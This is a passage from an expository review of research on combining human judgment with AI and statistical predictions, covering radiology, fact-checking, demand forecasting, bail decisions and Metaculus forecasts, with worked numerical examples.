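The three changes almost cancel when weighted by their shares, which explains why the average effect was close to zero. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the harm on its own, because in the researchers' model, a person who underweights the AI but accounts for the overlap always does at least as well with the AI as without it.

Some radiologists were better than others at combining the AI's judgment with their own, and 48% improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data for 15 findings, on which average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower improved by about 0.7 percentage points more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy better by one standard deviation improved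 by about 0.5 points more. These are associations, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

### Sending each case to one or the other

If people combine predictions badly, a hospital could divide the cases between the AI and radiologists instead. Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's answer, depending on the AI's probability. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. They concluded that cases should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist, unless radiologists learn to combine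 the AI's answer with their own judgment better.

The researchers left the formula out of this comparison because radiologists might change their reports if they knew that a formula would process them. Their conclusion is therefore about the best use of radiologists who either decide alone or revise after seeing the AI's answer. The formula's higher AUC suggests that a hospital might do better by using it to combine unaided reports with the AI's, though a radiologist would then have to read every case.

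In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested dividing work between people and an AI on a different task. About 3,500 members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with or without probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used the first 1,501 participants to decide which cases the AI should handle, then tested several arrangements on the remaining participants.

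| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without it | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |
| Formula that uses the AI's probability and people's judgments | 75.3% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. When the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the others made almost no difference. The formula also added very little, but it used judgments from people who had already seen the AI's probability, so the experiment doesn't show how much a formula could add with independent judgments.

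These participants made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but were far too sure of their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their use of the AI's probability would add only 0.1.

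The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, assuming that people would respond to a given probability in the same way as before. With web search, Sol alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Giving people Sol's probability and letting them decide every case would lower accuracy to a predicted 83.0%. The best division of work would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would improve on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

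### When advice makes a person less accurate

Amin and colleagues built a model of how shared evidence can make AI advice harmful. They split the effect of advice into two parts:

reduction in error = value of the AI's information − cost of misuse

With squared errors, the value of advice is how much the average squared error would fall if the person combined both sources perfectly. The loss from misuse is the average squared gap between that ideal answer and the one the person actually gives. Advice does harm when this loss is larger than the value.

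In one model, the person and the AI each see some of a large set of clues and report the average of the clues they see. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the person also sees. The person knows how accurate both averages are but combines them as if they were based on entirely different clues.

Suppose each clue equals the true answer plus an independent error with a variance of 1, and nobody has any prior idea of the answer. A person with eight clues averages them and has an error variance of 1/8, or 0.125. The AI has two clues, both of which the person already has. Believing that there are ten separate clues, the person gives their own average 80% of the weight and the AI's 20%. Each of the two repeated clues ends up with a weight of 0.2, and each of the other six has 0.1. The error variance is the sum of the squared weights:

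2 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.140

The advice had no value, and misusing it raised the variance by 0.015. If one of the AI's two clues is new to the person, only the other is counted twice, and the variance falls to 0.2² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.120. The person then does better with the AI than alone, despite the double counting. Giving all nine clues equal weight would produce the lowest possible variance, 0.111.

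A formula that had only the two averages could not reach 0.111. Its best weight for the AI is one eighth, which gives 0.117. To do better, someone must know which clue the AI repeated and subtract it. A doctor who knows the model has already used a particular blood test could in principle do this, so a formula isn't always the better combiner. But people seldom know what evidence a model has used.

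Underweighting the AI limits the damage from double counting. If the person gives the AI's clues a quarter of their usual weight, the variance falls from 0.140 to 0.126 when both clues are repeated, and from 0.120 to 0.119 when one is new. So persuading the radiologists to trust the AI more could have made them less accurate, unless they were also taught to allow for shared evidence.

The table extends the example to stronger AIs. The person always has eight clues and an error variance of 0.125 without help.

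| AI's clues | Clues the person already has | AI alone | Person who neglects the overlap | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.067 |

When the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always improves on the person alone. Above one half, advice from an AI with too few clues does harm. At an overlap of three quarters, the advice breaks even at four clues and helps only beyond that. If the AI is strong enough, it does better alone than the person does with its help, as in the last row.

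When Amin and colleagues also allow for prior knowledge, such as how common a disease is, they find cases where the person should never see the AI's answer. If the prior knowledge is as informative as the person's own clues, this happens when the overlap is above 75%. Whichever of the two is more accurate should then decide alone. With the same prior knowledge but an overlap of two thirds, showing the person the AI's answer works best only when the AI has between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as much evidence as the person.

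They argue that the overlap coefficient stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it draws on the same kinds of sources. A better AI then picks up new and repeated clues in the same proportions. If people never learn to allow for the overlap, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice. Even then, the person may have something to contribute. In the last row of the table, the AI alone has a variance of 0.071, and a perfect combination would lower it to 0.067.

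### The cost of committing first

Recording a judgment before seeing the model's answer avoids anchoring on that answer, but people who have committed to a view tend to give advice too little weight. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. People gave their own estimates much more weight than the advice. The researchers attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

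In the store example, this habit would make the manager's final forecast less accurate than the model's. Moving only 30% of the way to the model's forecast would cut the manager's error variance from 225 to 132, while moving the best distance, about three quarters of the way, would cut it to 81.5.

In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2012), Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel tested how well people use others' estimates when they have no opinion of their own. Participants estimated the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Some knew which food it was and could form their own view first, while others saw only the estimates. The second group was more accurate, because they weighed the estimates more evenly, but less confident.

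The manager should still form an opinion, because the store needs it if the manager knows, for example, that a competitor is closing. If a formula combines the forecasts, the manager can commit to a forecast first without that drawback, because the store uses the original forecast and it doesn't matter how the manager would have revised it.

People also find it hard to vary the weight they give to advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had people predict demand for products with help from an algorithm. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to give its prediction nearly the same weight every time. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which facts the algorithm had used reduced their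 errors by about a quarter.

For example, suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units every week. In an ordinary week, the manager forecasts 110 and sales are 100. In another week, the manager knows of a large order, forecasts 150 and is right. If the manager always averages the two forecasts, the final forecasts are 105 and 125, which miss by 5 units in the ordinary week and by 25 in the week with the large order. Using the algorithm's forecast in the first week and the manager's in the second would have removed both errors.

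A formula with one fixed weight has the same weakness. Its weight may be better on average than the manager's, but it gives the large order the same weight as a hunch. The store could ask the manager to record the order separately, as Einhorn's pathologists recorded the features of a slide, and have the formula add the order's effect to the algorithm's forecast.

The weight people give advice can also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung clots an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. A formula fitted to judgments the radiologists made after seeing the AI's output would need new weights as their behavior changed.

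### What the reviews of experiments measure

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, the published analysis covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, it did worse than the AI alone.

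A newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find studies, extract their results and update the analysis as new work appears. It also finds a shortfall, of 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap a great deal, so the larger figure is weak evidence that combinations have become worse.

Comparing a combination with the higher of the person's and the AI's scores probably makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, especially in small experiments. Even if the person and the AI are equally accurate, chance will make one of them score higher in any particular experiment, and the combination has to beat that score.

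In most of these experiments, a person sees the AI's output and makes the final decision, so a poor result can come from how the person used the AI. In the store example, the model's error variance is 100 and the manager's is 225. A manager who moves 30% of the way toward the model's forecast has an error variance of 132, which is worse than the model alone. If we swap the two variances and keep the error correlation at 0.2, the same habit gives 82, which is better than the manager alone. A good formula would reach 81.5, the best possible, in both cases. The manager's habit is therefore enough to produce the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, with a gain when the person is better and a loss when the AI is better.

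So when people with AI fail to beat the AI alone, their independent judgments may still have contained useful information. To test for that, researchers must record judgments from people who haven't seen the AI's answer, combine them with the AI's by a formula, and score the result on new cases. Results vary between tasks. The formula fitted to the radiologists' unaided reports beat the AI alone, and the Max Planck Society attributes the success of pooled human and AI diagnoses to humans and AI making different errors. On Shi and colleagues' safety tasks, however, combining independent answers brought no improvement on average.

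## Systems in use: demand planning, courts and public forecasting

Few organizations record what people thought before they saw the model's prediction. A sales planner opens the software and finds a statistical forecast already there, and a judge gets a risk score with the case file. We therefore can't use the correlation between the person's and the model's recorded errors to tell how often both would have been wrong if the person had worked alone.

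People also choose which forecasts to change. Suppose a planner changes the model's forecasts for 20 products and leaves 80 alone. If the 20 are harder to predict, their final forecasts may have larger errors than the other 80 even if every change helped. A fair test compares the model's forecast with the final one for the same 20 products. Companies can do this because they learn each product's sales whichever forecast they used. Courts often can't, because a judge who jails someone prevents the event the score was meant to predict. On public forecasting sites the outcome becomes known, but nobody records which forecasters consulted a model.

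### Half model, half manager

The best-known advice on combining model forecasts with managers' judgment comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). In five business forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager always beat either one alone. In cross-validated tests, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better single source did, a relative increase of 16%.

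Armstrong and Collopy (1998) point out in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* that Blattberg and Hoch did not estimate how much the errors shrank, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the gain of 0.09 in the share of variation explained was a 16% increase, the better source alone explained about 0.56 of the variation and the combination about 0.65. The unexplained share fell from 0.44 to 0.35, which reduced the error variance by about a fifth.

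Blattberg and Hoch also presented a method for isolating managers' intuition, or what they contribute beyond the facts in the database. The usual method is to predict the manager's forecast from those facts and treat the remainder as intuition. The remainder also reflects carelessness and passing moods, so it adds information only if it helps to predict sales. *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts* (2011) splits expert forecasts in a similar way to explain why averaging can work even when experts are biased.

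The 50:50 rule was designed for managers who forecast independently of the model. Most companies instead have planners adjust the model's forecast.

### Which adjustments helped

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) draws on about 66,000 forecasts for 1,536 products from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. Each record had the model's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production met regularly to review the model's forecasts and agree on changes. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, and the retailer changed between 8% and 14%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

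The table shows the results for the three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales, whatever their direction.

| | Forecasts that planners lowered | Forecasts that planners raised |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 3,392 | 4,013 |
| Average error, model | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Average error, after the change | 26.6% | 39.6% |
| Median error, model | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Median error, after the change | 15.7% | 17.6% |

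Lowering a forecast reduced both the median and the average error. Raising one reduced the median error but made the average much worse, because some of the increases were far too large.

The planners were fairly good at picking which products to change. The forecasts they raised had typically been about 10% too low, but ended up about 9% too high. The forecasts they lowered had typically been 14% too high and ended up 2% too low. So the planners knew something about coming demand, but they exaggerated good news. The journal version, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), also describes a general bias toward optimism.

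About a third of the increases should have been decreases. After such a mistake, a third of the planners' next changes to the same product's forecast were also in the wrong direction. If the planners had only expected a real rise in sales a month too early, their next change should usually have been right.

Some of the planners' contribution came from correcting weak models. The companies used basic, poorly tuned methods. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate than either the model's forecasts or the final ones. A better model might already have included some of what the planners added.

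The retailer's increases raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters, rather than predicting sales, were often choosing a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shelves wouldn't run empty. Scoring those figures as sales forecasts is unfair to the forecasters, although the retailer contributed to the confusion by calling them forecasts.

### When half an adjustment is better than all of it

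If the model forecasts 100 units and a planner raises this to 120, the average of the two forecasts is 110. Applying the 50:50 rule to adjusted forecasts therefore just halves every adjustment, as Fildes and colleagues point out.

If e is the model's error, a is the planner's change, and the company adopts a share k of each change, the remaining error is e − ka. The average squared error is lowest when k equals the average of e × a divided by the average of a². As with the store manager's weight, any positive share below twice the best one improves on the model. Adopting the whole change helps only if the best share is above one half, while adopting half of it helps whenever the best share is above one quarter. If the best share is one half, the planner's final forecast is no more accurate than the model's, but it still contains useful information, because adopting half of each change would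 be more accurate than either forecast.

*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) covers about 50 experts in 37 countries who forecast sales for a pharmaceutical firm based in the Netherlands. The experts received a model's forecasts before making their own. The best weight on the expert's forecast averaged about one half, though it varied a lot between experts. A mixture of the two forecasts was more accurate than either alone in 89% of the 444 pairs of country and forecast horizon. That share is probably too high, because the researchers chose each weight using the same data they used to score it.

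Franses and Legerstee (2010) studied a similar database covering 35 countries in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* They found that the experts' final forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's and more often worse. The experts had put too much weight on their own contribution. This result would occur if the most accurate combination of the two forecasts gave the experts' a weight of about one half or less.

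The companies could have used their own records to weight the model's forecast and the planner's change better. Fildes and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each, then tested the weights on later months. When the manufacturers' planners had raised a forecast, the median error was 21.0% for the model, 21.7% for the final forecast and 18.9% with the estimated weights. Halving the planners' changes gave a slightly lower error, 18.1%. When planners had lowered a forecast, their own weights were already close to the best, so a company would do better to treat increases and decreases differently.

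Banning small changes can make forecasts less accurate, although Fildes and Goodwin also call such changes a waste of time. When the researchers removed the smallest half of all changes in the same later months, the average error of the manufacturers' lowered forecasts rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of the removed changes had been in the right direction, though too small.

### Asking only for what the model lacks

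A company could also ask planners how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) proposed this approach in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and proved in simplified models that it gives more accurate predictions when people's answers contain random error.

Suppose a planner knows about special orders that move sales up or down with a variance of 100, and an algorithm already predicts everything else. To forecast total sales, the planner must also guess ordinary sales, and does so with an error variance of 225. Subtracting the algorithm's forecast from the planner's leaves the effect of the orders plus the planner's error. Adding this difference to the algorithm's forecast with the best weight reduces the error variance only from 100 to 69. If the planner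 instead estimates just the effect of the orders, with an error variance of 25, adding that estimate with the best weight reduces it to 20.

Ibrahim and colleagues supported the proposal with laboratory experiments, so it still needs testing in companies. The planner also has to know what information the algorithm already uses, to avoid counting it twice.

*Effective judgmental forecasting in the context of fashion products* (Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues, 2015) provides some related evidence from a field experiment on forecasts for new music products. When people forecast on their own, giving them both historical data and contextual information helped. When the researchers combined people's judgments with a statistical forecast, it was better to give people only the contextual information. The statistical model already handled the simple patterns in the data, and people were better at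 picking up more complicated relationships without the historical figures.

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) also found that accuracy depends on how human judgments and model predictions are combined. Training a model on a repeatedly updated mix of the two was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast or combining the two forecasts afterwards.

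It is less clear how long planners' extra knowledge stays useful. Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, added experts' past judgments to sales models as extra variables. On average, the experts' knowledge did not seem to match anything the models systematically left out. This may be because experts mostly know about one-off events, such as a large order, which a company must ask them about each time.

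### Bail and the missing outcomes

Courts can observe whether defendants released before trial return, but not whether jailed defendants would have returned if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision being evaluated determines which cases have an observed outcome, or label.

The following invented figures show why the problem prevents anyone from directly measuring the error correlation between a judge and an algorithm. Both classify the same 1,000 defendants.

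| Judge's decision | Algorithm's prediction | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Will return | 580 | 58 |
| Release | Will miss court | 120 | 36 |
| Jail | Will return | 120 | Unknown |
| Jail | Will miss court | 180 | Unknown |

In the last row, every defendant who would have returned counts as an error shared by the judge and the algorithm. There could be anywhere from 0 to 180 of these errors. Depending on the two unknown numbers, the error correlation could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.53. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

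Researchers also cannot safely use the outcomes of released defendants with similar records to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. The judge may have jailed someone because of something that happened in the courtroom. If that information was useful, the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggest, and researchers using this comparison would miss the judge's contribution.

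Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by using bail cases from New York City, where judges differed in strictness but received broadly similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of another 100 and 12 miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and let the algorithm pick 10 to jail. If 7 of those 10 had missed court, 8 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, so the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

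In a broader simulation, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These larger estimates depend on assumptions about jailed defendants. The comparison tests whether the algorithm can replace the judge, but doesn't show whether judges know something that would improve the algorithm.

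Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed that question more directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and the evidence suggested that they made more use of relevant private information. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group. A court that wanted to give these judges more discretion should first check that they still outperform the algorithm on new cases.

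Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Randomization lets them compare the judge's mistakes with and without the assessment, even though many outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700, of whom 600 behave well and 100 don't. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 622 behave well and 98 don't.

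Nobody knows how many defendants in each group would have behaved well if released, but randomization makes that number, R, about the same in both. The judge wrongly detained R − 600 people without the assessment and R − 622 with it, or 22 fewer. The judge also wrongly released two fewer people with the assessment, so it prevented 24 mistakes, whatever R is. This method compares totals, so it can't show which defendants both the judge and the algorithm would have misjudged.

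In the actual trial, the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that automatically following the assessment's recommendations would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

### Language models and the Metaculus crowd

People on Metaculus answer public questions that anyone can score later, so forecasting there has no selective-labels problem. Spiro used Metaculus to look for signs that language models had made human forecasts more alike. In 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions that had closed since 2019.

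The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some models may have learned the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions where this seemed most likely. All three models tended to overestimate the probability of events. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd.

Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from the error that all the models share because outcomes are uncertain, and the crowd's score gives a rough idea of how much. If we treat the crowd's error as unavoidable and assume that the models' remaining errors were unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.5. To reach 0.77, the remaining errors must also have a correlation of about 0.5. So the models probably do share avoidable mistakes, but these are correlated much less strongly than 0.77. This estimate is crude because the crowd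 may have had later news than the models.

Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. Those people answered different questions, and correlations between the economists in Elliott's study were mostly above 0.4. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

Spiro next tested whether the crowd had moved toward the models after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been moving toward the truth, so Spiro fitted this equation:

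crowd's change = constant + β₁ × (outcome − crowd's old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − crowd's old forecast)

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (p = 0.36), which means that if the models were 10 percentage points above the crowd's old forecast, the crowd would have moved up by about 0.2 points. The 95% interval for that movement runs from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points toward them.

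The test would have detected an effect of the estimated size only about 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but the published standard error implies that 500 would give less than a 50% chance and that about 1,300 would be needed.

The design also limits what the result shows. The later forecasts date from only about two months after the release, so they can't reflect any later influence. Forecasters at that time could not have consulted the three models in the study, which came out later. The Metaculus crowd forecast is a kind of median, so it would barely move if a few people copied a chatbot.

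Finally, Spiro compared the crowd's and the models' biases across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two tended to overestimate the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, although chance could easily have produced a change that large. Spiro suggests that the models had picked up existing human biases from their training data.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A correlation over five topics depends heavily on each one, and technology had only 16 questions in the earlier period. Without technology, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. Shared outcomes could also inflate the correlation. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both the crowd's and the models' forecasts would look too high, even if they had been reasonable. Spiro gives one figure per topic for the models, apparently based on both periods. Most of the questions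 came from the earlier period, so the models' figures would share more outcomes with the crowd's earlier forecasts than with its later ones. That alone could make the models' pattern look more like the crowd's earlier pattern.

### Where the field results match the experiments

The sales records support the experimental finding that people often have useful information but give it the wrong weight, though the direction of the mistake varies between studies. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and the pharmaceutical experts gave too much to their own views. Fildes and colleagues found that planners mostly gave the model's forecast too much weight, whereas people in an earlier laboratory study had ignored it. A company therefore can't apply a correction from an experiment to its own planners without checking their records.

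Some field evidence also supports weighting forecasts by formula. Armstrong and Collopy cite a study of US state governments in which states with formal procedures for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than states that used subjective weights. However, the states chose their own procedures, so those with formal ones may have been better at forecasting for other reasons.

The bail studies resemble the radiology experiment in two ways. Showing people the algorithm's output did not improve their average accuracy in Dane County, and some people in Angelova's study were much better than others at knowing when to depart from it. The evidence conflicts on whether the algorithm should decide alone. Kleinberg's algorithm did better than judges in New York, while the Dane County assessment did worse than the judge. Kleinberg's algorithm was trained on a very large set of local cases, whereas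 the Dane County assessment was a simple points system, so the difference in results may be due more to the tools than to the judges.

Spiro's result does not contradict the experiments in which people shifted their answers toward one shown on their screen. Metaculus users had to look for an answer themselves, and nobody knows how many did.

Field and laboratory results probably differ partly because people in the field have goals besides accurate prediction. Experimenters tell participants what to predict and score them on it. The retailer's planners were trying to avoid empty shelves, and a judge may release a risky defendant so that the person can keep a job. An analyst who scores such decisions only on sales or missed court dates will count some deliberate choices as errors.
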